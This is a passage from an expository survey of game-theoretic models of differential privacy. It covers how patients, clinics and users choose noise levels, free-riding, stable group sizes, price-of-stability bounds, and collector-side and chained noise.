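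With steeper costs, everyone sends something, but people no longer divide the work in the most useful way. Consider an example with ten participants and a cubic curve, where each participant's attribute is a whole number from −10 to 10. When p is 1.01, the precision people supply is close to the optimal design. When p is 1.2 or 3, the people at zero supply the most precise records, although the optimal design doesn't use them. Linear costs therefore lead to the best division of labour but the worst total, which improves as costs become steeper.

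### How much the group loses

Everyone gains from a larger group. With p equal to 2, each patient's total cost at equilibrium is 0.614 in a group of ten, 0.273 in a group of a hundred and 0.126 in a group of a thousand. But larger groups also fall further short of what they could achieve by cooperating. The total cost at equilibrium is 1.5 times the cost at the social optimum for ten patients, 3.1 times for a hundred and 6.7 times for a thousand. Because there is only one equilibrium, these ratios are both the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

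*Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* gives two upper limits on the price of stability. The first is n, and it holds for nearly any privacy cost. The proof uses the potential function, which is lowest at the equilibrium. The group's total cost counts the variance n times instead of once, so it lies between the potential and n times the potential. The equilibrium's total cost is therefore at most n times the potential at the social optimum, and that potential is no higher than the optimum's total cost.

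The tighter limit applies when the privacy cost rises at least as steeply as λ^p. The price of stability is then at most n^(q/(p+q)), or n^(1/(p+1)) when q is 1. With q = 1 and p = 2, the limit is 2.2 for ten patients, 4.6 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. Gast and colleagues prove the limit by taking the social optimum and dividing everyone's precision by n^(1/(p+q)). If the equilibrium were worse than the limit allows, this less precise version of the optimum would have a lower potential than the equilibrium, which is impossible because the equilibrium minimizes the potential.

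Their theorem adds that no smaller limit would be correct, but the algebra behind that part drops a factor of n^q. With the factor restored, the price of stability in their example is

n^(q/(p+q)) · (p + q/n)/(p + q)

In a large group this is p/(p+q) of the limit, or two-thirds when p is 2 and q is 1, which matches the ratio of 6.7 for a thousand patients. The example still shows that the loss can grow with n as quickly as the limit does.

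Roussillon and colleagues prove the same limit for the price of anarchy. They can do so because their game has no equilibrium in which everyone stays out and the estimate is useless. Each patient plans for every set of attributes she might have, so her plan alone gives a usable estimate. When their game has several equilibria, they all have the same total cost.

The limit on the price of anarchy is highest when the privacy cost is linear. It then equals the square root of n if q is 1, and it approaches n as q grows. But the price of anarchy is a poor guide to whether the estimate keeps improving. For a thousand patients, it is about 16 with linear costs and 6.7 with a p of 2. It keeps rising in both cases as the group grows, although the average stops improving only with linear costs. A hospital that wants an accurate result should look at how fast the variance falls. The price of anarchy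 is more useful for judging how well the patients fare overall, since it also counts their privacy.

### Can the hospital weight the records differently?

If the patients will not send better data, the hospital might try to use their data better. Gast and colleagues corrected the 2013 theorem of Ioannidis and Loiseau and found that the standard precision-weighted average is sure to be the best choice only if everyone's privacy cost has the same p.

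A shared p matters because it fixes the ratio of privacy costs to variance at equilibrium. Suppose q is 1 and nobody has reached the precision of a true reading. If everyone raised their precision by 1 per cent, total privacy costs would rise by about p per cent and the variance would fall by about 1 per cent. The potential is at its lowest point at equilibrium, so these changes must cancel out, and p times the total privacy costs must equal the variance. The potential at equilibrium is therefore always 1 + 1/p times the variance, whichever weighting the hospital uses. For the ten patients, where p is 2, privacy costs add up to 0.292, half the variance of 0.585. Any weighting other than the one with the lowest variance gives a higher variance for every possible set of records, so it raises the lowest point of the potential and, with it, the variance at equilibrium.

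When p differs between people, the ratio of the potential to the variance depends on who bears the privacy costs, and the argument breaks down. Gast and colleagues give an example with two people. The first has a privacy cost of λ^1.01, where λ is her precision, so she bears some cost even for a noisy record. The second has a cost of λ^20, which is close to zero until her precision approaches 1. With standard weights, the first person chooses a precision of only about 0.15, the second chooses 0.85, and the variance is 0.99. If the analyst moves 11 percentage points of weight from the second person to the first, the first person's noise harms the estimate more. She therefore has a stronger reason to reduce it, and her precision rises to about 0.26, while the second person's falls slightly. The variance drops to 0.96, even though the new weights are not optimal for the records the analyst receives.

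Moving more weight than this makes the estimate worse, because the error from the wrong weights outgrows the gain from better data. In a second example, four people have exponents of 1.01 and 1.1, and the best shift lowers the variance only from 0.9955 to 0.9950. In tests on regressions with several unknown coefficients, the largest gain found seemed to shrink as the number of coefficients grew.

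They prove that the possible gain is limited. If people's exponents lie between p_min and p_max, the harm from inaccuracy under the standard weights is at most

p_max·(q + p_min) / (p_min·(q + p_max))

times the harm under any other weighting the theorem covers. With exponents between 2 and 3 and q equal to 1, this comes to 1.125, so a cleverer weighting could cut the variance by 11 per cent at most. For the two people in the first example it comes to 1.9, far more than the 3 per cent or so that the analyst gained, and the authors suspect that the true limit is lower. When q is 1, the figure never exceeds 2, however much people differ.

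The limit does not depend on n, so, as Roussillon and colleagues point out, a different weighting cannot change the rate at which the estimate improves. For a thousand patients with a p of 2, the variance at equilibrium is ten times the variance at the social optimum. Changing the weights would not narrow that gap, because the patients all have the same p.

The theorem covers weightings that differ from the standard one by an amount that doesn't depend on the precision people choose. The hospital could instead make that amount depend on each patient's precision, for example by giving precise records even more weight than their precision justifies. Under such a rule there may be several equilibria or none, and Gast and colleagues leave open whether the rule could do better than the standard weighting.

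## What happens if only contributors get the result?

Organisations that pool their data can keep the result to themselves, so anyone who wants it has to join. Bassily and colleagues study such groups. Their examples of pooling include a European network in which 24 research organisations combined genetic data on more than 600,000 people. Members can still free-ride by sending very noisy records. Under some assumptions about privacy, each new member beyond the first few makes the average less accurate, until the group falls apart.

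### The cost of being a member

Suppose that each of many clinics holds one figure between 0 and 1, such as the share of its patients who recover on a certain drug. Each wants to know the average across all clinics but would rather not reveal its own figure. A clinic that joins the group picks an ε, adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, and sends the result. The group takes a plain average of what its n members send. Each member then has the following cost:

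σ²/n + (2/n²)·(sum of 1/ε² over all members) + c·n^α·ε

The first two terms are the variance of the average due to natural variation and to added noise. The last term is the member's privacy cost, which rises in proportion to its ε. A clinic that stays out has no privacy cost, but its only estimate of the average is its own figure, so its total cost is σ².

The factor n^α describes how the privacy risk changes with the size of the group. Bassily and colleagues let α range from −1 to 1 and connect three values with real settings:

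- **α = 0** describes ordinary local noise. Each clinic's noisy figure is visible to others, and no amount of further computation on it can weaken the protection that ε gives, so the size of the group makes no difference.
- **α = 1** describes groups in which every other member is a threat. In an auction, for example, a bidder is worse off the more rivals know something about what it is willing to pay. More members also means more places from which the data could leak.
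- **α = −1** is their reading of systems that add noise locally but use cryptography to reveal only the total. In a larger group, each figure is harder to make out in the total, so the same ε costs less privacy.

The value of −1 for α is optimistic. If an onlooker sees only the total of n noisy figures, the noise in that total has a standard deviation √n times as large as one member's noise. It therefore hides each member roughly √n times as well, not n times, so α is about −1/2. Above −1/2, larger groups stop getting better averages.

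### How much noise members add

When a clinic raises its ε slightly, its privacy cost rises at a rate of c·n^α. Its own noise adds 2/(n²ε²) to the variance of the average, and this falls at a rate of 4/(n²ε³). The clinic does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

ε = (4/(n^(2+α)·c))^(1/3)

A planner counts the gain in accuracy for all n members and chooses

ε = (4/(n^(1+α)·c))^(1/3)

The planner's ε is n^(1/3) times as high as the one members choose for themselves. Under both formulas, a clinic that cares eight times as much about privacy as another gets half the ε.

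Because the clinics' group takes a plain average, a clinic's best choice depends on the size of the group but not on how much noise the others add, which makes the model easy to solve. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a harder game from machine learning. Many clients train a model on their own data, each choosing its own ε, and a server also takes a plain average of their updates. An equilibrium exists, but computing it is impractical for realistic numbers of clients because each client's best choice depends on everyone else's.

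Suppose that all the clinics are alike, with c = 0.1, σ² = 1 and α = 0. Figures between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance as high as 1, but the scale doesn't affect the outcome. If σ² were 0.25 and c were 0.0125, every ε would double and every cost, including the cost of staying out, would fall to a quarter of its value.

| Members | ε they choose | Variance | Cost per member | Planner's ε | Variance | Cost per member |
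|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2.154 | 0.715 | 0.931 | 2.714 | 0.636 | 0.907 |
| **10** | 0.737 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 1.587 | 0.179 | 0.338 |
| **100** | 0.159 | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.047 | 0.121 |
| **200** | 0.100 | 1.005 | 1.015 | 0.585 | 0.034 | 0.093 |

If a planner sets the noise, the average keeps improving as the group grows. When members choose their own noise, the average is most accurate with nine members, at a variance of 0.467, and gets worse as more join. A hundred clinics get a much less accurate average than ten do, because each of the hundred adds noise with a standard deviation of 8.9, about nine times the natural spread of the figures, instead of the 1.9 a planner would choose.

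The hundred members would all be better off if they all used the planner's ε. The noise they choose instead lowers each member's privacy cost by 0.058 but worsens each member's accuracy by 0.757. If one clinic switched to the planner's ε by itself, its privacy cost would rise by the same 0.058, but the variance would fall by only 0.008. The members therefore face the same problem as Ana and Tom.

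### When the group falls apart

A clinic that stays out has a loss of 1. In a group of 200, each member's loss is 1.015, so all of them would rather leave, and the group dissolves. Once α is 0, a group of identical members can grow only to about 2σ⁶/c² before members do better by leaving. If the clinics cared a tenth as much about privacy (c = 0.01), the limit would be nearly 20,000 members, though the average would be most accurate with 27.

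If a few clinics leave, the rest do not settle into a stable smaller group. In a group of 190, each member's cost is 0.9987, slightly less than the cost of staying out. But a clinic outside would want to join, because it expects a cost of 0.993 if it assumes the members' noise will stay the same. Once it joins, all 191 members adjust their noise to the larger group, and each one's cost rises to 1.0003, so they would all rather be out.

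Bassily and colleagues call a group Nash-stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, given the noise the members currently add. They prove that when all the clinics have the same c, only a group containing every clinic can be Nash-stable. With 200 clinics, that group is too large to be stable, so no group is stable.

A more forgiving test lets outsiders join only if every member would still prefer being in to being out after everyone has adjusted their noise. A group that passes is called robust to valid entry. The group of 190 passes because it can turn away the 191st clinic. It achieves almost nothing, though, because each member is better off than an outsider by only 0.0013 and ten clinics have to stay out.

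Members might use a stricter veto and block any newcomer who would make them worse off than they are now. Bassily and colleagues mention this kind of rule, called individual stability, but do not analyse it. Under this rule the group would stop growing at twelve clinics, where each one's cost is lowest, at 0.540. The model allows only one group, but if the 200 clinics could split into twenty groups of ten, each clinic's cost would be 0.542. That is much lower than the cost of being alone, but still almost six times the 0.093 that a planner could achieve with all 200 together.

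When clinics differ in their concern for privacy, it is harder to predict who joins. In one of the paper's examples, six clinics have values of c between 0.0018 and 0.017, σ² is 0.25 and α is 1. The three least concerned clinics can form a stable group with the fourth or with the fifth, but not with both. If the fifth is in, its cost is 0.2489, just below the 0.25 it would face alone. The fourth clinic is less concerned about privacy, but joining at that point would raise its cost to 0.2510, so it stays out. Which group forms therefore depends on whether the fourth or the fifth joined first. Bassily and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable group always consists of the least concerned clinics if each clinic's c is at least twice the next one down. Without such gaps, finding the stable groups can mean checking every possible combination of members.

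Higher natural variance σ² makes the shared average more valuable, because a clinic knows less on its own. But it can also make a Nash-stable group unstable. The members' choice of ε does not depend on σ², but an outsider who preferred to stay out may now want to join. In an example with nine clinics, a stable group exists when the standard deviation is 0.25 but not when it is 0.4. This cannot happen under the more forgiving test, where higher variance only allows larger groups.

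All of this assumes the clinics know one another's privacy concerns. A clinic needs to know only how many members there are to choose its ε, but to decide whether to join, it has to predict how much noise the others will add, which depends on how much each of them cares about privacy.

### How much is lost at each α

Let N be the number of clinics that could join. Bassily and colleagues compare the best stable group with what a planner would do if the planner could decide both who joins and how much noise each member adds. If no group is stable, they count every clinic as being on its own. For large N, the price of stability depends on α as follows:

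| α | Variance when members choose ε | Variance under a planner | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1 to −1/2** | Changes as N^((2α+1)/3) | Falls as N^((2α−1)/3) | Grows as N^(2/3) |
| **Between −1/2 and 1/2** | Does not improve with N | Falls as N^((2α−1)/3) | Grows as N^((1−2α)/3) |
| **Above 1/2** | Does not improve with N | Does not improve with N | At most 4/3 |

The price is the same, up to a constant factor, whether it measures total cost or only the variance of the average.

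If α is below −1/2, privacy costs shrink fast enough that everyone joins and the average becomes more accurate as the group grows. With α at −1, a hundred of the clinics in the example choose an ε of 0.737 and get a variance of 0.047. A planner would choose an ε of 3.42 and get a variance of 0.012. Each clinic's cost is about three times what it would be under the planner's choice, and with a thousand clinics it is twelve times. At exactly −1/2, the exponent in the first row is zero, and the variance for these clinics would level off at 0.17 as more joined.

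When α is between −1/2 and 1/2, a range that includes ordinary local noise, a planner would still want every clinic in the group, but the clinics cannot sustain a large one. At an α of 0, the largest group that can survive has 190 members, whether there are 200 clinics or 200,000. With 200,000, nearly all of them end up alone.

When α is above 1/2, the price of stability is low because even the planner can't achieve much. Adding members raises everyone's exposure so quickly that the planner would form a small group or none. When α is 1, no group would be worth forming for the clinics in the example, even with the planner's noise. Their price of stability is therefore exactly 1, although they learn nothing from one another.

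The gap is therefore largest where members are most willing to stay. When α is below −1/2, nobody wants to leave, so all the loss comes from the noise. Bassily and colleagues conclude that the main problem is members' freedom to choose ε rather than their freedom to join or leave. This is because the gap shrinks to a constant factor at every α if a designer sets one ε for all members and lets them decide only whether to take part.

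### Why more members can make the average worse

In the noise-choosing game of Ioannidis and Loiseau, members also added more noise as the group grew, but when p was above 1, the average still improved slowly with every newcomer. The results differ mostly because the two models measure the loss of privacy differently.

In the earlier game, the privacy cost was c·λ^p, where λ is the precision of a record. In the clinics' group, the cost is proportional to ε. A very noisy record has a precision of about ε²/2, so the clinics' cost is proportional to the square root of λ, which means p = 1/2. When everyone in the earlier game adds the same noise, the variance changes as n^(−(p−1)/(p+1)). With p = 1/2, this is n^(1/3), so the variance rises with the size of the group. The clinics' formula gives the same rate when α is 0.

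A p below 1 makes the privacy cost concave in precision, so each further cut in precision lowers that cost by more than the last one did. As a group grows, its members therefore add noise faster than new members can make up for it. For the clinics, the cost is concave as long as a record has less than a quarter of the precision of a true figure. At a σ² of 1, that means an ε below about 0.8, which is the case for every group of ten or more in the table.

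Whether more members help or harm thus depends on how quickly people's discomfort grows with ε. Bassily and colleagues follow a large literature in assuming that discomfort is proportional to ε, and the definition of differential privacy partly supports this. If a person would suffer some harm with probability r had her record been different, she suffers it with probability at most e^ε·r, which is about r + ε·r for small ε. Her added risk is then at most proportional to ε, but it may grow more slowly at first.

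### What the plain average does

The result that all hundred clinics add the same noise also depends on the plain average. Suppose the group used a precision-weighted average instead. If all n members add the same noise, so that each record has precision λ, the variance of the average is 1/(nλ). If one member then sends nothing, the variance rises by 1/(n(n−1)λ) to 1/((n−1)λ). The member's gain from contributing is avoiding this increase.

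Its privacy cost follows from the condition for its best ε, which is the same under both kinds of average when all records are equally noisy. At that ε, the privacy cost is 4/(n²ε²). Since 1/λ is σ² + 2/ε², dividing the gain by the cost gives

(2 + σ²ε²)·n / (4(n−1))

In a large group ε is small, and the ratio is close to one half. For the hundred clinics it is 0.51, because contributing improves the average by 0.0081 but does 0.0159 of harm to the clinic's privacy. If the group still gave the result to a clinic that sent nothing, each clinic would do better to send nothing, so the outcome in which everyone adds the same noise would not last. With these values of c and σ², it lasts only in groups of up to five.

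If the other 99 clinics keep an ε of 0.159, their records are so noisy that a clinic does better by raising its own ε to 1.56 than by sending nothing. This cuts the variance from 0.80 to 0.56 and the clinic's total cost from 0.820 to 0.718. But once a few clinics send accurate records, the rest have no reason to send anything. In one equilibrium, five clinics each choose an ε of 1.17 and the other 95 send nothing. The variance is 0.49, and each contributor has a total cost of 0.61, against 0.49 for each free-rider. There are also equilibria with three or four contributors. None of these improves as more clinics join, since newcomers would send nothing too.

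Precision weighting therefore gives the hundred clinics a more accurate average than the 0.80 they get from a plain one, but it leaves a few of them supplying all the data. A plain average keeps everyone contributing because each record counts equally, so a clinic that sent pure noise would ruin the average for itself and everyone else.

Roussillon and colleagues warn that the same feature lets one very noisy record damage the whole result. Suppose 99 clinics have a c of 0.1 and the hundredth has a c of 100. Its ε would be a tenth of the others', and its noise alone would roughly double the variance, from 0.80 to 1.59. A precision-weighted average of the same records would have a variance of 0.81.

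But such a clinic would not join if only members got the result, because its cost would be 3.2 in the group and 1 outside. A clinic would still join the other 99 if it cared up to about 25 times as much about privacy as they do, and even at that limit it would raise the variance only to 0.86. The damage that Roussillon and colleagues describe is therefore more of a danger when a study publishes its results or when participation is compulsory.

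Weighting by precision is the best way to combine records whose noise is already fixed, but this does not carry over to central noise, which the collector adds to the combined result. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade, 2023) studies a collector who has to respect a different ε for each person. The collector must add enough noise for whoever has the highest ratio of weight to ε. Weighting each record in proportion to its ε makes these ratios equal, but it can make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose 999 people ask for an ε of 0.1 and one person asks for no protection. Her ε is infinite, so her record would get all the weight, and the expected squared error could be as high as 0.25. Better weights bring the error down to the order of 0.0001.

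With the best weights, the error depends mostly on the people who ask for the most privacy. If a thousand people ask for an ε of 0.1 and the others ask for 0.5 or more, the collector does best to give all the others an ε of 0.18. A higher ε would not make the estimate more accurate, so the others get more privacy than they asked for.

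## Does it matter who adds the noise, and when?

A collector that adds the noise itself can promise everyone a fixed ε and adjust the noise to the number of people who take part, or it can announce a fixed amount of noise in advance, so that each person's privacy depends on how many people join. People then choose only whether to join. Ghosh and Ligett (2013), in *Privacy and coordination*, study this second arrangement, which they consider closer to real life. Few collectors promise a formal guarantee, and most people find it easier to accept or refuse a request than to say how much they value their privacy.

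### Cover from a crowd

Suppose the hospital again rescales blood pressure to run from 0 to 1, and announces that it will add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01, or 1.2 points of blood pressure, to the average, however many patients send readings. With this central noise, each of n participants has an ε of 100/n. If all thousand patients join, ε is 0.1. If only ten join, it is 10, which gives them very little privacy. Each person who joins therefore gives the others a little more privacy, an effect that Bassily and colleagues represent with an α of −1.

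In Ghosh and Ligett's model, each person has a limit, the highest ε she will accept, and joins if she expects ε to be no higher. For example, if she gains v from taking part and loses c for each unit of ε, her limit is v/c.

Whenever one patient is willing to join, so is everyone with a higher limit. An equilibrium is therefore a threshold, t. Patients with limits of t or more join, the others stay out, and the resulting ε is exactly t. If N people could join, the noise has a scale of b, and F(t) is the share of people with limits below t, the threshold satisfies

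(1/(b·N)) · (1 − F(t)^N)/(1 − F(t)) = t

The left-hand side is the ε that a participant expects if she knows the distribution of limits but not any other person's limit. In a large group, F(t)^N is practically zero, so the left-hand side reduces to the ε at the expected turnout.

Suppose the thousand patients' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everybody joined, ε would be 0.1, and the hundred patients with limits below 0.1 would leave. With 900 left, ε rises to 0.111 and about eleven more leave. The group settles at 887 members and an ε of 0.113. The equation also has a solution in which 113 patients join and ε is 0.887. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a lone participant would have an ε of 100.

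The group of 113 is a tipping point. If patients expect 120 people to join, they expect an ε of 0.83, which 167 of them would accept. With 167 members, ε is 0.6, which 400 would accept, and the group keeps growing until it reaches 887. If patients expect 105 people to join, they expect an ε of 0.95, which only 48 would accept. With 48 members, ε would be about 2, which nobody would accept.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Patients who join | Tipping point | Typical error of the average |
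|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 points** | 0 | none | no average |
| **0.8 points** | 724 | 276 | 1.0 points |
| **1.7 points** | 887 | 113 | 1.8 points |
| **3.4 points** | 947 | 53 | 3.4 points |

A hospital that adds too little noise loses all its patients, so adding more can make its average more accurate. Ghosh and Ligett also prove that extra noise always raises turnout at the equilibrium with the most participants, but lowers it at some others. They show that these others are unstable, so a small change in expectations would upset them. In the table, the smaller equilibrium shrinks from 276 patients to 53 as the noise grows. This helps the hospital, since fewer patients need to join before others will follow.

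### Coordination and free-riding together

In the noise-choosing game, a patient adds more noise to her own record when she expects the others' records to be accurate. Here, by contrast, she is more willing to join when she expects others to join, so turnout is a coordination problem. The same thousand patients can end up with 887 participants or none, depending on how many others they expect to join.

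Free-riding remains because no patient considers the privacy protection she gives others by joining. At the larger equilibrium, a patient who accepts an ε of at most 0.10 stays out because joining would give her an ε of 0.113. If taking part is worth the same v to everyone, joining would leave her worse off by 0.13v. It would also slightly lower everyone else's ε, and those gains add up to about 0.28v. The patients as a group would therefore be better off if she joined, even before counting the benefit of a more accurate average.

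All this assumes that taking part brings a benefit that outsiders don't get, such as personal recommendations based on the result. If the hospital publishes the average for everyone, a patient who stays out still gets the average and keeps perfect privacy. By joining, she would reduce its variance by only 0.0003 out of 3.1, so hardly anyone would join for accuracy alone.

Ghosh and Ligett prove that turnout at the best equilibrium approaches 100 per cent as the population grows. With 100,000 patients and the same noise, 99,900 would join, and the tipping point would still be about a hundred people. But nobody joining remains an equilibrium unless somebody is willing to join alone. For patients whose limits never exceed 1, that would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 170 points. A useful average therefore depends on these patients expecting one another to take part.

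Some people may care so little about privacy that they would join in any case. Luo and Jennings (2020) include such people in their model in *A Differential Privacy Mechanism that Accounts for Network Effects for Crowdsourcing Systems*. Each user receives a payment for joining and loses θ·ε, where θ is her sensitivity to privacy and ranges down to zero. Users repeatedly compare the payment with their loss at the ε implied by the latest turnout. One example has three equilibria, with low, middling and high turnout. If users initially expect 40 per cent to join, participation falls to the low equilibrium. If they expect 60 per cent, it rises to the high one. The middle equilibrium, at about 53 per cent, is unstable.

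This game does not always have multiple equilibria. If many users have similar sensitivities, a small change in expected turnout changes many of their decisions at once, which creates a tipping point. Luo and Jennings prove that there is a single stable equilibrium if turnout responds weakly enough to expectations. Almost no real group meets this condition, but it is not necessary. In their simulations, there was still only one stable equilibrium when sensitivities were spread evenly, and for some uneven distributions.

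A collector could try to remove the guesswork by displaying a running count of participants. Each person then joins only once the count is high enough to give her the privacy she wants. But Ghosh and Ligett point out that if nobody is willing to go first, the count stays at zero. This would happen with the hospital's patients unless about 120 of them agreed to join together.

Without a count of participants, people may get less privacy than they expected. The hospital's turnout at the larger equilibrium would vary by about ten patients either way, so a patient at the threshold has roughly an even chance of getting slightly less privacy than she requires. In another of Ghosh and Ligett's examples, where nearly everyone joins, the chance of this happening to someone at the threshold levels off at about 1.75 per cent as the population grows.

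Medical data poses a harder problem because people's privacy limits may depend on the values they would report. Ghosh and Ligett assume they do not, which is reasonable for film ratings or many online polls. But if patients with very high blood pressure are the most worried about privacy, they are the ones who stay out. The average is then too low even with 887 participants, and the noise announced by the hospital does not correct it.

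### When both sides can add noise

People can add noise themselves instead of leaving it to the collector. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, hides a person's web searches among random decoy searches, and CacheCloak requests location-based information along several possible routes so the service cannot tell which one its user is taking. Pawlick and Zhu (2016), in *Two-Party Privacy Games*, study a game in which users can add noise to their records and the collector can add noise to the average. The collector first announces how much noise it will add, and the users then choose how much to add. For simplicity, all n users choose the same amount and act as one player.

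Let S be the variance of the collector's noise and s the variance of the noise in each user's record. The users minimise

a·(S + s/n) + c/(n·S + s) + k·s

The first term is the harm from an inaccurate average, the second is the loss of privacy, and the third is the trouble of adding noise. S is multiplied by n in the privacy term because each record makes up only 1/n of the average, so variance S in the average hides a record as much as variance nS in the record itself would. The collector's total loss has the same form, with weights A, C and K, but its third term depends on S instead of s.

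The users' best reply is to bring the total, n·S + s, up to a target:

√(c·n/(n·k + a))

Users add no noise if the collector's noise already reaches the target, and otherwise they add exactly the difference. If the collector adds only part of the target, users add that much less, so the accuracy and privacy of the average stay the same and the collector has done extra work. The collector does better by adding either no noise or all of it, so in equilibrium only one side adds noise.

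Pawlick and Zhu conclude that the collector adds the noise if and only if

n·k + a > (c/C)·(A + K)

which is the condition for it to want more noise than the users do. Suppose the users have weights of 1 for accuracy, 1 for privacy and 0.1 for the trouble of adding noise, while the collector has 10 for accuracy, 0.1 for privacy and a negligible K. The collector then takes over once there are more than 990 users. If it cared twice as much about accuracy, it would wait until there were more than 1,990. In Pawlick and Zhu's own example, the switch comes at about a thousand. Numbers matter because a collector with many users can hide them all with a little noise in the average, whereas each user's trouble in adding noise stays the same.

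The condition is exact only if adding noise costs the collector almost nothing. Otherwise the collector has a further reason to leave the noise to the users, who will add it at their own expense, so wanting slightly more noise than they do is not enough to make it take over. The cost functions imply that the right-hand side of the condition must be multiplied by (1 + √(K/(A + K)))², which lies between 1 and 4.

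Pawlick and Zhu assume that users fear only someone who sees the published average. Users who distrust the collector still need local noise. The model also treats the loss of privacy as infinite when nobody adds noise. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because many people use services that publish statistics without noise.

### A promise that stops users adding noise

Treating all users as one player leaves out any free-riding among them. Pawlick and Zhu (2017) let each user decide separately in *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization*. In their mean-field game, each user responds to the average behaviour of a large crowd. The collector, who is training a model to classify people, moves first by promising to add some noise to every record.

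An accurate model is worth v to a user, complete exposure of her data harms her by h, and adding any noise has a fixed cost of f. Pawlick and Zhu conclude that each user adds either no noise or the maximum, which is large enough for one user's noise to make the model worthless. Without a promise from the collector, a user who adds noise thus has a payoff of −f. If she adds none, her payoff is v − h when the others send true data and −h when they don't. This leads to three cases:

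- **h below f:** nobody adds noise.
- **h between f and f + v:** each user adds noise if the others do and sends true data if they do.
- **h above f + v:** everybody adds noise and the model is useless.

In the middle case, noise can spread through the crowd. Suppose v is 1, f is 0.5 and h is 1.2. When everyone sends true data, each user has a payoff of −0.2, and adding noise would reduce it to −0.5. But if the others' noise has already ruined the model, a user has no accuracy left to lose, and adding noise improves her payoff from −1.2 to −0.5. Pawlick and Zhu assume that users settle on the better outcome, so they expect noise only when h is above f + v.

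The collector can then prevent it. It has to promise enough noise that what remains of a user's privacy loss is no greater than f, the cost of adding her own. With the formula Pawlick and Zhu use for privacy, the promised noise needs a standard deviation of

s = 1/ln(h/(h − f))

If an accurate model is worth V to the collector and adding noise costs it F, the promise leaves it with V·e^(−s²/(ρ²n)) − F. Here ρ is a setting of the training method that limits how closely the model fits the data. Without the promise the collector gets nothing, so the promise is worthwhile if

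s²/(ρ²n) < ln(V/F)

Pawlick and Zhu write this condition as 1/(ρ²n) < ln(V/F)·ln(h/(h − f)), but by their own privacy formula the last logarithm should be squared.

Suppose h is 3, v is 1 and f is 0.5, so that everyone would add noise if the collector did nothing. The collector must then promise noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5. If ρ² is 0.1, V is 10 and F is 1, a collector with 1,000 users ends up with 6.4. With 100 users, the promised noise would make the collector lose 0.5, so it does better to give up on the model. The promise becomes worthwhile at about 131 users. A collector that values accuracy more is more willing to promise noise, because the alternative is a model that is worth nothing.

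The users have to believe the promise, because once they have sent true data, the collector could raise its payoff from 6.4 to 10 by leaving the noise out. Pawlick and Zhu treat the promise as binding, and suggest that the collector could keep it by recording data at a low resolution, so that it never holds the precise values.

The prediction that users send true data when h is below f + v is much less reliable, because it ignores moderate amounts of noise. Suppose there are 1,000 users in the example where h is 1.2, with the same ρ. One user who adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 hides her data almost completely but reduces the model's accuracy by only 2.5 per cent. Her payoff rises from −0.2 to 0.45. If everyone does the same, the model is worthless and each user's payoff is about −0.52. This is the same free-riding problem that Ana and Tom face, and in this model it arises once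 h is somewhat larger than f. The collector's promise still works, because it limits each user's remaining privacy loss to f, so adding any amount of noise can't raise her payoff.

### Adding noise in turn

Users can also share one another's noise if they add it in sequence. In Li, Huang and colleagues' *Chained-DP* (2023), the first user adds noise to her value and passes the result to the second, who adds his own value, with or without more noise, and passes on the total. The last user sends the sum to a server, which divides it by the number of users. The noise stays in the running total, so it protects everyone who comes after the person who added it.

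Each user wants to minimize the sum of the total variance of everybody's noise and α divided by the square root of the variance in the running total when she passes it on. Here α is the weight she gives to privacy, and is unrelated to the α of Bassily and colleagues. She therefore adds just enough noise to bring the variance in the running total up to (α/2)^(2/3), or none if it is already at least that high.

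Suppose Ana, Tom and Ruth add noise in that order, with weights of 2, 16 and 54 and therefore targets of 1, 4 and 9. If Ana adds only her own target of 1, Tom adds 3 and Ruth adds 5. The total is 9, and Ana's cost is 9 + 2/√1 = 11. If Ana adds all 9 at once, Tom and Ruth add nothing. The total is still 9, but all of it now protects Ana, so her cost falls to 9 + 2/√9 = 9.67. Adding more than 9 would make the result less accurate for little extra privacy. In equilibrium, the first person therefore adds as much noise as the most worried person wants, and the others add none.

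The collector in Pawlick and Zhu's earlier model also moves first and knows that others will make up any shortfall, but it adds no noise. It gets the same privacy whoever adds the noise, so it leaves that work to the users. Ana is protected only by noise that is in the total before she passes it on, and adding it takes her no effort in her model.

If the three acted alone, each would add noise up to her or his own target, for a total variance of 14 instead of 9. The chain lowers everybody's cost:

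| | Ana | Tom | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each adds noise alone** | 16 | 22 | 32 | 70 |
| **In a chain** | 9.7 | 14.3 | 27 | 51 |
| **Social optimum of the chain** | 6.1 | 12.2 | 28.8 | 47.2 |

The chain still has too much noise, because Ruth's target determines the total. A planner would choose a variance of 5.2, which would suit Ana and Tom better and Ruth slightly worse. If all three had the same target, the chain would reach the optimum, since nobody would add noise beyond it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend grouping people with similar preferences when splitting a long line into shorter ones.

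In their simulations with ten users, the chain had much lower error than local noise and was very close to the optimum. The gap between the chain and local noise narrowed as the number of users grew towards 100, because averaging over many people makes both errors small. The chain's relative advantage still increased. If targets are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, as in the simulations, n users acting alone add about (n + 1)/2 times as much noise variance as a chain does. That is 5.5 times as much for ten users and about 50 times for a hundred.

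Li and colleagues measure inaccuracy by the total noise, without dividing it by n² to get the variance of the average. If users instead care about the average and all have the same α, those who act alone behave like the clinics with local noise, and the variance due to noise rises as n^(1/3). In a chain, it falls as n^(−2/3), so a larger group gets a more accurate average.

This accuracy requires users to trust their neighbours. Tom adds no noise, so if Ana and Ruth compare the total he received with the total he passed on, the difference is his exact value. To make this harder, Li and colleagues cut each person's data into pieces and send each piece down a line with the users in a different random order. This can protect most of a long record, such as an update to a machine-learning model, but not a single blood pressure reading, which has no pieces to separate. They calculate that, even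 with this measure, the risk of exposure is acceptably low only if the chance of any given user colluding is below about 11 per cent in a line of ten, or about 1 per cent in a line of a hundred. They suggest lines of 3 to 20 people, partly for this reason and partly because passing the total along a longer line is too slow.

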